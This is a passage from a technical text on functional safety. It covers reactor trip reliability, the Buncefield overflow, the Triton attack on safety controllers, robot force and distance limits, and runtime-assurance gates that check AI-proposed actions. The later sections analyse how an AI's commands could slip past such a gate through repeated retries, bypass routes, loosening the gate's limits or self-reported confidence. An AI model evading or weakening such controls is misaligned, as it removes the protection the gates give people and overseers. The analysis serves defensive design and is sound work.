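| Two channels, either can trip | 0 | 0.000026 | 3.9 million years | Yes |
| Two channels, either can trip | 10% | 0.00046 | 220,000 years | Yes |
| Two channels, either can trip | 5% | 0.00024 | 410,000 years | Yes |
| Three channels, any can trip | 10% | 0.00044 | 230,000 years | Yes |
| Three channels, two must agree | 10% | 0.00050 | 200,000 years | Yes |

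Adding a third channel that can trip the reactor on its own hardly lowers the failure probability, because a common cause disables all three channels. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause almost halves that probability. Money is therefore better spent on making the channels different, for instance by using different types of sensor, running the cables along separate routes and having different people test each channel.

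If any channel can shut the reactor down, one faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown, called a nuisance trip. The last design prevents this by requiring two out of three channels to agree, which raises the failure probability only slightly.

The table uses the simplest model, which assumes that a common cause disables every channel. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, multiplies the common-cause term by a factor that depends on how many channels there are and how many must work. This factor changes how designs with three channels compare.

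The result depends mostly on *β*, the hardest input to measure. Two channels miss the target if common causes account for more than about 22 per cent of failures. A plant rarely has enough double failures to measure *β* directly, so engineers usually estimate it from a scored checklist that covers factors such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. A safety case that reports 0.00046 should explain its 10 per cent value for *β* at least as carefully as the failure rate.

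The calculation also assumes that every part is duplicated. If the company buys two sensors and two logic solvers but only one valve, and valves account for half of the dangerous failures, the valve alone fails on 0.0022 of demands, more than twice the limit.

### The safety requirements specification

The safety requirements specification records what the trip must do, so the people who design, test and maintain it work from the same requirements. For the reactor, the specification's main entries might read as follows.

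| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | The pressure stays below 10 bar; the trip acts at 8 bar |
| Response time | The feed valves close within 10 seconds of the pressure reaching 8 bar |
| Safe state | Feed off, cooling at full flow; the valves close by spring if power fails |
| Reliability | At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands |
| Test interval | A full test of both channels every 12 months |
| Bypass | One channel at a time, for at most 8 hours, with written permission from the shift manager |
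| Restart | By hand, after an operator has found the cause |

The gap between 8 and 10 bar serves the same purpose as the 20 centimetres above the float switch. Suppose the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar per second and the trip takes 10 seconds to act, which adds 1 bar. Material already in the vessel could add another 0.5 bar as it reacts, and the sensor could read 0.2 bar too low. The pressure could then reach 9.7 bar. If a later change to the process doubled the rate of rise, the pressure could reach 10.7 bar, and the trip would act too late even if every part worked.

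Cutting all power would also stop the cooling pumps while the contents were still producing heat, so the specification of the safe state has to list what keeps running.

A bypass temporarily disables a trip so that staff can repair it or start up the plant. Nine hours of full bypass is about 0.001 of a year, which would use up the trip's allowance for the year if the reactor kept running. The entry therefore permits bypassing only one channel at a time, and a company that needs longer bypasses should require extra precautions while they last.

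### Proof tests and independent assessment

The formulas assume that each test finds every hidden failure, but HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* reports that tests sometimes miss them. Testing would destroy some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppression powder. Staff cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or cannot do so without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. A badly chosen method can also miss faults, especially when a working channel hides the failure of another.

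If the reactor's yearly test finds 90 per cent of hidden failures and the rest remain until the ten-yearly overhaul, the failure probability of the two-channel trip rises from 0.00046 to about 0.0009, just within the target. If the test finds 80 per cent, the probability is about 0.0014 and the trip misses the target. A test that only sends a simulated pressure signal to the logic solver would not reveal a blocked connection between the vessel and the sensor.

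A functional safety assessment checks the whole argument. HSE describes it as a judgement about the functional safety and integrity the system has achieved. IEC 61511 requires an assessment before the hazard is present, which here means before the reactor first receives its feed. It also requires the team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. The assessors would check that the installed valves are the type in the calculation, that their measured closing time is under 10 seconds, and that the test procedure matches the assumed interval and coverage. Later assessments compare these assumptions with experience. If the pressure control has failed three times in two years, the assumed rate of 0.1 failures a year is too low.

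### Buncefield: two unreliable safeguards on one tank

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire spread to over 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday morning. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), describes how both of the tank's level controls failed.

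The first was a gauge that showed the tank's level on a screen in the control room. It stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was filling. The three high-level alarms all took their readings from the gauge, so none sounded. Staff habitually relied on these alarms to tell them when to act. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour ignited just after 6:01.

The second was an independent switch near the top of the tank, which should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically. After each test, a padlock had to hold the switch's test lever level, because otherwise the lever could drop and disable the switch. The installers thought the padlock only prevented tampering and did not fit it. A technician could therefore test the switch successfully and leave it unable to work. The test also bypassed the part of the mechanism that the tank's floating lid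 was supposed to lift.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle, but they did not record the fault consistently, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Not every failure would lead to an overflow, since staff noticed many of them, but failures were far more frequent than the one in ten years assumed for the reactor. An earlier risk assessment had counted the gauging system as a SIL 1 protective layer, although it was part of the ordinary controls.

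In early April 2004 staff knew that the tank's previous switch was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not have a replacement until 1 July. Because of that gap alone, the protection was unavailable for nearly a quarter of the year, more than 200 times the reactor's allowance of 0.001. A neighbouring tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months.

The gauge and the switch were physically separate and failed for different reasons, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that each device's unreliability increased the dependence on the other, and that managers did not examine the two together. A layer-of-protection analysis that multiplied two small failure probabilities would have missed this connection. The evidence needed to find it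 was in the site's fault and test records rather than its design drawings. The operator's safety report, which it had to submit to the regulator, did not match what staff did.

Checking whether the gauge's readings were plausible could also have helped. Later versions of its software could raise an alarm if the reading stayed the same while the tank was meant to be filling, which would have given staff about two and a half hours to respond.

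### Triton: an attack on the trip itself

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware now known as Triton. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the intruders moved through the company's office and plant networks to the safety system and gained control of its logic solvers. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

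The attack failed because a fault in the attackers' software caused the safety system to shut the plant down automatically. The investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports two such shutdowns. According to the indictment it summarises, the attackers intended the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal.

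The reactor's formulas do not apply to such an attack because they treat failures as chance events. An attacker can disable both channels at once and then raise the pressure. The trip's probability of failure on demand is then close to one, however often the company tests it. Two identical logic solvers on the same network offer little protection, but a spring-loaded relief valve still opens because it contains no software.

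Separate sensors and valves are therefore not enough if the control system and the trip share a network. The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks, connecting the computers used to program them to nothing else, and using a one-way link to send any data that other systems need. It also advises companies to lock the controllers in cabinets, audit the keys that put them into programming mode, and show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in that mode.

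The IEC 62443 series of standards gives companies a method for securing industrial control systems. The company divides the plant into zones, restricts the connections between them and assigns each zone a security level. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The safety system would normally have its own zone with few connections. IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety system since 2016. The third edition of IEC 61508 will also address malicious action in its hazard and risk analysis, but leave the detailed security requirements to IEC 62443 and related standards.

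A security level describes the kind of attacker a zone should withstand, not how often an attack will succeed, so engineers cannot use it as a probability in a layer-of-protection analysis. The reactor's safety case needs a separate argument that nobody can change the trip from the control network, supported by network drawings, access records and tests of the connections. Staff must also recheck the trip after each security update, since an update to a logic solver's software could introduce a fault into both channels at once.

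## Speed, distance and force limits for robots

An industrial robot arm can usually stop, as a chemical plant can, but people may be standing within its reach while it moves. Factories traditionally used cages to keep people out. A cage gets in the way where people and robots pass parts to each other, so engineers need measurable limits that protect people without a cage.

ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets speed, distance and force limits for robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine an arm with a gripper, sensors and a workplace. ISO revised both parts in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. It found that the new edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification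 for people and robots sharing a workspace, and turned what had been recommendations into requirements. The new edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot". A light arm with rounded edges is still dangerous if it holds a knife, so only a whole application, including the tool and the task, can count as collaborative.

Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot arm before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the pain threshold.

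### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring resembles the drone's braking rule, except that the obstacle is a person who may be walking towards the robot. The arm must start to stop when the distance between them falls to

*S* = *v*(*r* + *t*) + *wr* + *b* + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂

Here *v* is the person's speed, *w* the robot's speed, *r* the reaction time and *t* the time the arm takes to stop once it begins braking. The table explains each term for an arm that moves towards the person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed in ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective sensors.

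| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(*r* + *t*) | Distance the person covers before the arm has stopped | 0.64 m |
| *wr* | Distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| *b* | Distance the arm covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| *C* | Intrusion allowance: how far a hand can reach past the point where the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
| *Z*₁ | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
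| *Z*₂ | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |
| *S* | Total | 1.86 m |

The arm's movement adds only 0.25 metres. The largest term is the intrusion allowance, *C*, because the example assumes a laser scanner near the floor that detects legs but not an outstretched arm. A camera that tracked hands could reduce *C* to almost zero and the total to about one metre, but the safety case would have to show that the camera never fails to detect a hand. The calculation doesn't cover a person who runs.

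### Letting the robot touch people

Power and force limiting requires a robot to move slowly enough that a collision does not hurt a person. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this speed from a simple model that treats the robot as a mass *M* moving at speed *v*, the body part as a mass *m* at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.

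1. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is *Mv*/(*M* + *m*).
2. By then the kinetic energy has fallen by *μv*²/2, where *μ* = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*).
3. The spring has absorbed that energy. A spring pressing with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*).
4. Setting the two energies equal, with *F* as the largest permitted force, gives the speed limit:

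*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula from the assumption that the masses stick together after impact. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound.

The final draft of the 2025 edition gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and an energy limit of 0.49 joules, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024). The energy limit is *F*²/(2*k*), so the formula becomes *v* = √(2 × 0.49/*μ*). The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore has an estimated effective mass of 12 kg, which makes *μ* 0.57 kg and the speed limit 1.3 m/s.

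That limit applies when the hand can recoil. If the hand is trapped between the arm and a table, it behaves like an infinitely heavy object, and *μ* rises to 12 kg. A trapped hand also stays under pressure after the impact. For contact lasting more than half a second, the standard permits at most half the force, and therefore a quarter of the energy. Together, these changes reduce the speed limit to 0.14 m/s, about a ninth of the limit for a free hand.

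The standard's method halves the force limit for a trapped hand but leaves *μ* at 0.57 kg, which would allow a speed of 0.65 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should treat a trapped body part as immovable. Their version is physically right, so an integrator who follows the standard exactly could run the arm more than four times too fast. The final draft also contains a simpler rule that allows contact at up to 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which heavy robots exceeded the force limits even at that speed.

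The *v* in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the person. If someone swings a hand at 1.6 m/s into a stationary robot arm, the collision exceeds the 1.3 m/s limit, and no limit on the robot could prevent it.

### How good the pain thresholds are

The force and pressure limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. Earlier German recommendations on acceptable forces supplied further measurements. Nobody in these studies was hit by a robot, so the standard extends the results to impacts by doubling the permitted force for contact shorter than half a second.

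The evidence is probably good enough for blunt contact, because pain starts well before injury, so an error in the threshold is more likely to cause a bruise than a broken bone. However, ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that the limits rest on little data and may change. Researchers have since measured pain in real impacts and found wide variation between people.

The evidence is much weaker for sharp contact. Thumm and colleagues cite tissue experiments in which edged tools damaged skin at forces within the ISO limits when the tissue could not move away. They therefore allow only 0.02 joules for an edge against a trapped hand, compared with 0.49 for a blunt surface. This lower limit cuts the permitted speed by a factor of five. The standard's force limits assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, but the corner of a metal sheet can be far smaller. The safety case should therefore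 treat a change of gripper or workpiece as a change to the limit.

### Making the monitor reliable

An accurate distance or speed limit protects people only if the monitor works. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of such monitoring functions by performance level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
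| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d. The new edition lowers this to level b for small robots, whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. For all others it keeps level d, or SIL 2 on the scale used in process plants. If a robot runs 6,000 hours a year, a protective function at level d should fail dangerously less than once in 166 years.

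The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. If the scanner fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, the safety controller 0.2 times and the brakes 0.1 times, the total is 0.6, which is within level d. Replacing the scanner with a camera that fails dangerously twice per million hours raises the total to 2.3 and drops the function to level c, however good the other parts are.

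Designers reach the higher levels with reliable parts, two channels instead of one, automatic self-tests and precautions against common-cause failures. The self-tests serve much of the purpose that yearly proof tests serve for a reactor's trip. As with SILs, developers must also follow a disciplined software process.

AI-based detection is hard to fit into this scheme. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), an Amazon Robotics proposal for warehouse vehicles, sets a target of detecting at least 98 per cent of hazards. If a person stepped into a vehicle's path once an hour, a system that just met the target would miss someone every 50 hours on average. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the AI could not provide the protection by itself.

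A performance level also doesn't ensure that the settings are correct. If an integrator types 1.68 metres instead of 1.86, the monitor will reliably enforce the wrong distance. The new edition requires a checksum, a number computed from the settings that changes if anyone alters them. The checksum reveals later tampering, but only a second person or a test on the finished robot will catch the original mistake.

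### Measuring stopping time and contact force

The integrator has to confirm the assumed figures on the finished installation. To measure stopping time, the integrator runs the arm at full speed with its heaviest load and longest reach, then moves a test object into the scanner's field. A recorder measures the time from that moment until the arm is still, so the result includes every delay. The integrator repeats the test several times and uses the longest time in the formula.

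Brakes wear, so the integrator's figure can go out of date. If the example arm's stopping time grows from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the required distance increases from 1.86 to 2.28 metres. The new edition adds safety functions that limit stopping time and distance during operation. Reaction time can also grow. In one of Negri's hypothetical scenarios, a site runs 50 vehicles instead of the planned 20, and the AI's delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s would then travel another 0.32 metres before reacting.

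For power and force limiting, the 2025 edition requires measurements of force and pressure, which the 2011 edition did not. A typical test has four steps:

1. The integrator identifies each place where the arm could hit or trap someone, and which part of the body it would touch.
2. A force sensor goes at that place, mounted on a spring as stiff as the body part. Pressure-sensitive film covers the contact surface.
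3. The arm runs its real program into the sensor several times, with its real tool and load.
4. The integrator compares the peak force in the first half-second with the limit for impacts, and the force that remains with the limit for trapping.

If the arm fails the test, the integrator can slow it down, round off an edge or pad the surface, and then test it again. The formula alone is not enough, because a robot's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues report that the standard's estimate is often too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, but in some postures it is too low, which is unsafe.

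### A verified filter between a learned controller and an arm

Both methods limit what the arm does regardless of who or what commands it, so they can also constrain a controller that learned its behaviour. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) describes a controller that learns by trial and error while a "shield" checks the motion its actions would produce. The shield runs these checks more often than the controller chooses actions, and ensures that the arm has stopped completely before any collision could occur.

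Thumm and colleagues extended this work with SARA shield, which permits contact at harmless speeds. In each control cycle, it does the following:

1. It plans one short step towards the controller's goal, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. It computes all the places that the arm and every part of the person's body could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. If they could touch, it works out whether the arm could trap the body part against a table, a wall or another part of the robot.
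4. It compares the arm's energy with the limit for that body part, the tool's shape and the type of contact.
5. If the plan passes, the arm takes the step. If not, the arm follows the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

This is the Simplex architecture again, except that a harmless collision also counts as an acceptable outcome. To measure how much the safeguard reduces the robot's performance, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated a robot working in the same space. The table shows how much of its path the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with a robot that had no safeguard.

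| Safeguard | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the stop-before-contact shield. The team then drove the arm into a force sensor 100 times, using four tool shapes and the limits for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

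These results are strong evidence that the energy calculation works, but weaker evidence about the whole system, because in the force tests the team gave the shield the body part's position instead of having the system detect it. The proof also assumes that the tracking system's errors and delays stay within known bounds, that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s and that nobody pushes into the arm. The robot followed a scripted path rather than a learned controller's commands. The guarantee covers any proposed motion, so it would also apply to a learned controller, but one that often moved the robot towards people would trigger more braking and complete less work.

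Other researchers limit energy directly with an "energy tank", software that tracks how much more energy the controller may put into the arm. When the tank is empty, the controller can add no more. One team showed that a learning controller can do its task within such an energy budget. Choosing the budget is difficult because the arm stops before finishing if the budget is too small, and a budget that is too large never restrains the arm. Zanella and colleagues also warn that even a limited amount of energy can be dangerous if the arm releases it all at once.

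### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All these safeguards end by stopping the arm. The 2025 edition requires an arm to hold a safe position when the power fails, and brakes on its joints can do this. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power creates a new hazard.

Suppose a 60 kg robot is 1.6 metres tall. If it topples like a rigid pole, it can hit anyone within 1.6 metres, and its head reaches the floor at nearly 7 m/s. The fall releases about 470 joules. The energy limit for a blunt blow to the chest is 1.6 joules, so a blow that transferred even 1% of the fall's energy would exceed it.

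A walking robot is more like an aeroplane than a robot arm because it has to stay under control until it reaches a safe position. Its fallback therefore has to keep the motors running while the robot finishes its step, lowers itself and reaches a position it can hold without power. The battery, motors, balance sensors and balancing software all become part of the safety function, and the safety case needs evidence for each. Keeping people further away is simpler, but the formula for the separation distance then needs extra terms for the robot's height and the steps it takes before it can stop.

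Existing standards leave a gap for legged and self-balancing robots in workplaces. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap in workplaces closed to the public. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, at which ISO's national members comment on the text, so manufacturers have no finished standard to follow yet. The draft covers only the robot, and ISO plans a separate part on integrating it into a workplace.

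Deployment of humanoid robots is moving faster than the development of safety standards for them. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), China has developed more than 400 humanoid models and wants the capacity to deploy 10,000 units by the end of 2026, but its draft plan for at least 100 key standards runs to 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

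### Stopping in the middle of an action

Even a robot that cannot fall may be in a bad position to stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers must approve an exit state for each action in advance, in case someone withdraws the robot's permission to act. Withdrawn permission differs from a fault or a hazard because the robot may be working perfectly and endangering nobody when it happens.

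Suppose an arm fits 30 kg batteries into vehicles. Its exit plan might read as follows.

| Moment when permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Gripper empty | Stop at once |
| Carrying a battery | Set it down on the nearest stand, then stop |
| Battery half inserted | Back out along the same path, set it down, then stop |
| A worker is steadying the battery | Hold still with the power on until the worker has moved away |

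In three of the four cases the robot keeps moving or holding a load after its permission has ended, so somebody has to authorise the exit. Gill-Lakhowal asks companies to record who approved it, what authority the robot had throughout and how quickly the withdrawal of permission reached the actuators. The distance and force limits must stay active during the exit because a person may step into the arm's path while it puts the battery down.

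Existing controls may already define some exits, such as the position a valve takes when it loses power, but engineers need to check that these cover every action. Negri's proposal for warehouse vehicles likewise uses graded responses instead of a choice between normal running and an emergency stop. The vehicles would slow to 1 m/s within two metres of a person and to 0.5 m/s within one metre. Amazon Robotics had not yet scheduled the field trials when Negri presented the proposal in March 2026.

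Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing an exit plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. Random tests can miss short phases. If the battery is half inserted for 1 per cent of the cycle, 100 random withdrawals have a 37 per cent chance of missing that phase, so engineers should also test each phase on purpose.

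## What changes when an AI proposes the actions

A gate treats a command the same way whether a person, ordinary software or an AI sent it. This suggests that engineers can make the safety argument once, for the gate, and the company can then retrain or replace the AI as often as it likes. The X-62A's engineers relied on this when they revised AI agents between flights.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when the arrangement is sound. Their results cover every possible "generator" (the controller that proposes actions), including one that knows the machine's true state and searches for weaknesses in the gate.

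### Repeated attempts

AI planners often produce many candidate actions, or try again after a refusal. Suppose a drone is 11 metres from a wall, which is too close to keep flying at 10 m/s. Each time the AI proposes a path at that speed, the gate takes a fresh distance reading. The readings are noisy, so the gate wrongly approves 5 per cent of these proposals. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

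1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The AI needs no bad intent for this to happen, because ordinary retrying is enough.

The effect of repeated proposals depends on how the gate's errors are related. If the gate checks every proposal using the same reading, its errors coincide and the chance of at least one error stays at 5 per cent. In the worst case the errors never coincide, so the chances add up to 50 per cent after 10 proposals and 100 per cent after 20. A designer could keep the total at or below 5 per cent in every case by allowing at most 50 proposals and reducing the chance of error on each to 0.1 per cent. The gate would then also have to enforce the limit on proposals.

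### Approving the actions in advance

Wan and colleagues instead recommend that the gate work out the allowed actions before it checks any proposal. It keeps only the actions that are safe in every state the sensors cannot rule out. If the sensors place the wall between 12 and 14 metres away, the gate allows speeds up to 10 m/s, the highest speed from which the drone can stop within 12 metres. However many speeds the AI proposes, any speed up to 10 m/s passes, and anything faster triggers the fallback.

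The first part of their main theorem states that, at a single step, the highest chance any AI could have of getting an unsafe action past the gate equals the chance that the allowed set contains an unsafe action. An unsafe proposal can be accepted only if the set contains an unsafe action, and when it does, an AI that knows the true state can find that action and propose it. A guarantee that covers every AI must therefore limit the chance that anything in the set is unsafe, rather than only limiting the error on each proposal separately.

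An action counts as "unsafe" here unless there is a demonstration that the limit will hold and the fallback will remain available. Some actions that are unsafe in this sense would do no harm, so the condition is necessary for controlling what passes the gate but not for avoiding accidents.

The second part covers a whole mission, such as one flight. The chance that the machine breaks its limit at any time is at most

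Γ + Σ*ε* + *η*

| Term | What it covers | Example on the drone | Illustrative value per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ | The true state falls outside the gate's range at some point in the flight | The wall is 11 metres away, but the range is 12 to 14 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Σ*ε* | The chance, added up over all steps, that the set contains an action that is not safe throughout the range | A random simulation misses a path that ends in a collision | 0 |
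| *η* | The argument made at the design stage fails, for example about the fallback | The brakes are weaker than the designers assumed | 1 in 10,000 |

With these values, the drone breaks its limit on at most one flight in 5,000. The bound has no term that describes the AI, so it stays the same if someone replaces the AI, even in mid-flight.

Γ is easy to underestimate because it applies to all the measured quantities together, over the whole flight. If a gate uses 13 quantities and gives each a range that is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 13 ranges are right at once only 51 per cent of the time.

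The middle term is zero if the gate computes the set with a fixed, verified calculation such as the braking formula. If it uses random simulations instead, each decision has a small chance of error, and these chances add up. A gate that makes five decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, adds 0.018 to the bound in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore want estimating the state to be the only probabilistic step.

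The theorem assumes the gate is working, so a safety case has to add the chance of a hardware failure. It also assumes a single gate between the AI and the actuators. A plant with one gate on the feed valve and another on the cooling pumps needs further analysis, because each gate may lack information that the other has.

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots whose AI generates several short motions at once. The method draws eight motions, discards those that fail a safety check, and uses a learned score to choose among the rest. The paper proves that any motion that passes the check keeps the robot within the limit, provided that errors in predicting the robot and its surroundings do not exceed stated bounds. Because the same bounds apply to every motion, this guarantee holds however many motions are drawn, including on retries, and however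 one is chosen.

Checking the proposed motions before choosing one also improved performance. On a simulated task with a limit on effort, the robot finished within the limit in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent when the AI chose its top-ranked motion first and a filter then corrected it. An approved motion can still lead to a position from which the AI proposes nothing acceptable. A version that looked several decisions ahead avoided most of these positions, raising success in another simulation from 81 to 99 per cent.

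### Margins measured with a different AI

The bound holds for every AI only if the gate's margins also hold for every AI. The drone's margins come from its brakes and sensors, which do not change when someone retrains the AI. Other gates use a model of the machine's motion learned from data, and their margins are based on the model's observed errors. Those errors depend on which controller was flying when the data was collected, so the margins may not hold for a different AI.

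In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) set the margin of a barrier filter to cover 95 per cent of its prediction errors under the controller that had collected the data. When they trained new controllers for simulated four-rotor drones, the same margin covered as little as 3 per cent of the errors.

Only about 3 per cent of the variation in the original controller's commands was independent of the drone's state, so the model could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state. It even had the direction of a command's effect wrong for one of the four motors. Its predictions were still accurate for the original controller, so a test with that controller would not have revealed the fault.

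Collecting data with larger random variations in the commands raised coverage to between 88 and 96 per cent. Recalculating the margin for each new controller worked less well, because the margin grew five- to thirteenfold and the motors no longer had enough power to satisfy the altitude limits. A prediction error matters only when the drone is close to a limit, so poor coverage does not always lead to an accident. But a new AI may fly closer to the limits than the old one did.

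Kushwaha and Biron instead freeze the AI and the filter and test them together in fresh simulated runs. The tests put an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe run without assuming anything about the model. With the filter added after training, 114 of 120 conventionally trained controllers passed, compared with 78 without it. Each test result applies only to the combination of AI and filter tested, so a company that retrains the AI has to repeat the test. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, warns against giving mathematical guarantees and test results the same unqualified "safe" label.

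### No way around the gate

The theorem also requires that the AI has no route to the actuators except through the gate. Suppose one command in 1,000 reaches the drone's motors without passing the gate, and one in 100 of the AI's commands is unsafe. One command in 100,000 is then both unsafe and unchecked. At five commands a second, that happens about every five and a half hours, however good the gate is.

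The AI must not be able to loosen the gate's limits either, as it could if it had permission to change the gate's settings. Less obviously, it could also loosen them if it both plans the route and estimates the distance to the wall from camera images. The gate's range of distances then depends on the AI, and retraining the AI can change Γ. The gate needs its own distance sensor to keep the safety argument independent of the AI.

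The gate can safely use some information from the AI, such as a request for a lower top speed, which only removes actions from the allowed set. A rule that skips the check whenever the AI reports high confidence is unsafe. An AI that always reports high confidence would never be checked, and an overconfident AI would go unchecked in just the cases where it is wrong. Wan and colleagues show that no gate with such a rule can offer a useful guarantee that holds for every AI.

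The reactor's safety case already needs much of the evidence for this rule, because it must also show that an attacker cannot bypass the trip. If the AI can write and run its own software, the tests should also cover every account and network connection it can use.

### When the sensors cannot tell safe from dangerous

A gate cannot make up for missing information. Suppose the drone approaches a glass door that may be open or shut. Flying through is safe only if it is open, and the camera images look much the same in both cases. Wan and colleagues' second theorem states that for any gate

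*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *ᾱ* is the gate's permitted chance of allowing an unsafe action when the door is shut, and *β* is its permitted chance of refusing the flight when the door is open. *δ* measures how much the readings differ between the two cases. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the readings always show whether the door is open.

The gate decides from the readings, so its chance of approving the flight can differ between the two cases by at most *δ*. That chance must be at least 1 − *β* when the door is open and at most *ᾱ* when it is shut, so 1 − *β* cannot exceed *ᾱ* + *δ*. The table applies this limit to a designer who accepts a 1 per cent chance of approving a flight into the glass.

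| Difference between the readings, *δ* | Least possible chance of refusing when the door is open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.98 | 1% |

A more capable AI or a better gate cannot improve on these figures using the same readings. Taking more pictures helps only if pictures of an open door differ, even slightly, from pictures of a shut one. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass by its echo, would increase *δ*.

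If better sensors are not available, Wan and colleagues identify three ways out:

1. **Rule out the dangerous case in advance.** The building's owner removes the door, so the gate no longer has to consider a closed one.
2. **Allow only actions that are safe in both cases.** The drone may fly around the door, or approach it slowly enough to stop before the glass.
3. **Hand over to the fallback.** If no proposed action is safe in both cases, the drone hovers or lands.

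A safety case should say which of these it uses for each identified ambiguity. A company may also accept a stated risk, but then it needs evidence of how often the door is shut. Deliberately false readings can create the same ambiguity. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that if an attacker controls enough of a gate's measurements to make a dangerous course look safe, every gate that relies on those measurements must miss some dangers or interrupt some safe operation.

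### More demands on the reactor's trip

All the conditions so far concern whether the gate decides correctly. An industrial trip's safety case also depends on how often the trip has to act, and an AI can change that frequency without altering the trip itself.

In the reactor example, the two-channel trip failed on 0.00046 of demands. Suppose the company lets an AI choose the operating pressure. The AI finds that the reactor produces more at higher pressure and runs it nearer the limit, where small disturbances that used to be harmless become dangerous. If dangerous excursions rise from 0.1 to 1 a year, ruptures become ten times as frequent.

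| Arrangement | Dangerous excursions per year | Missed by alarm and operator | Ruptures per million years | Within the target of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original control system | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 4.6 | Yes |
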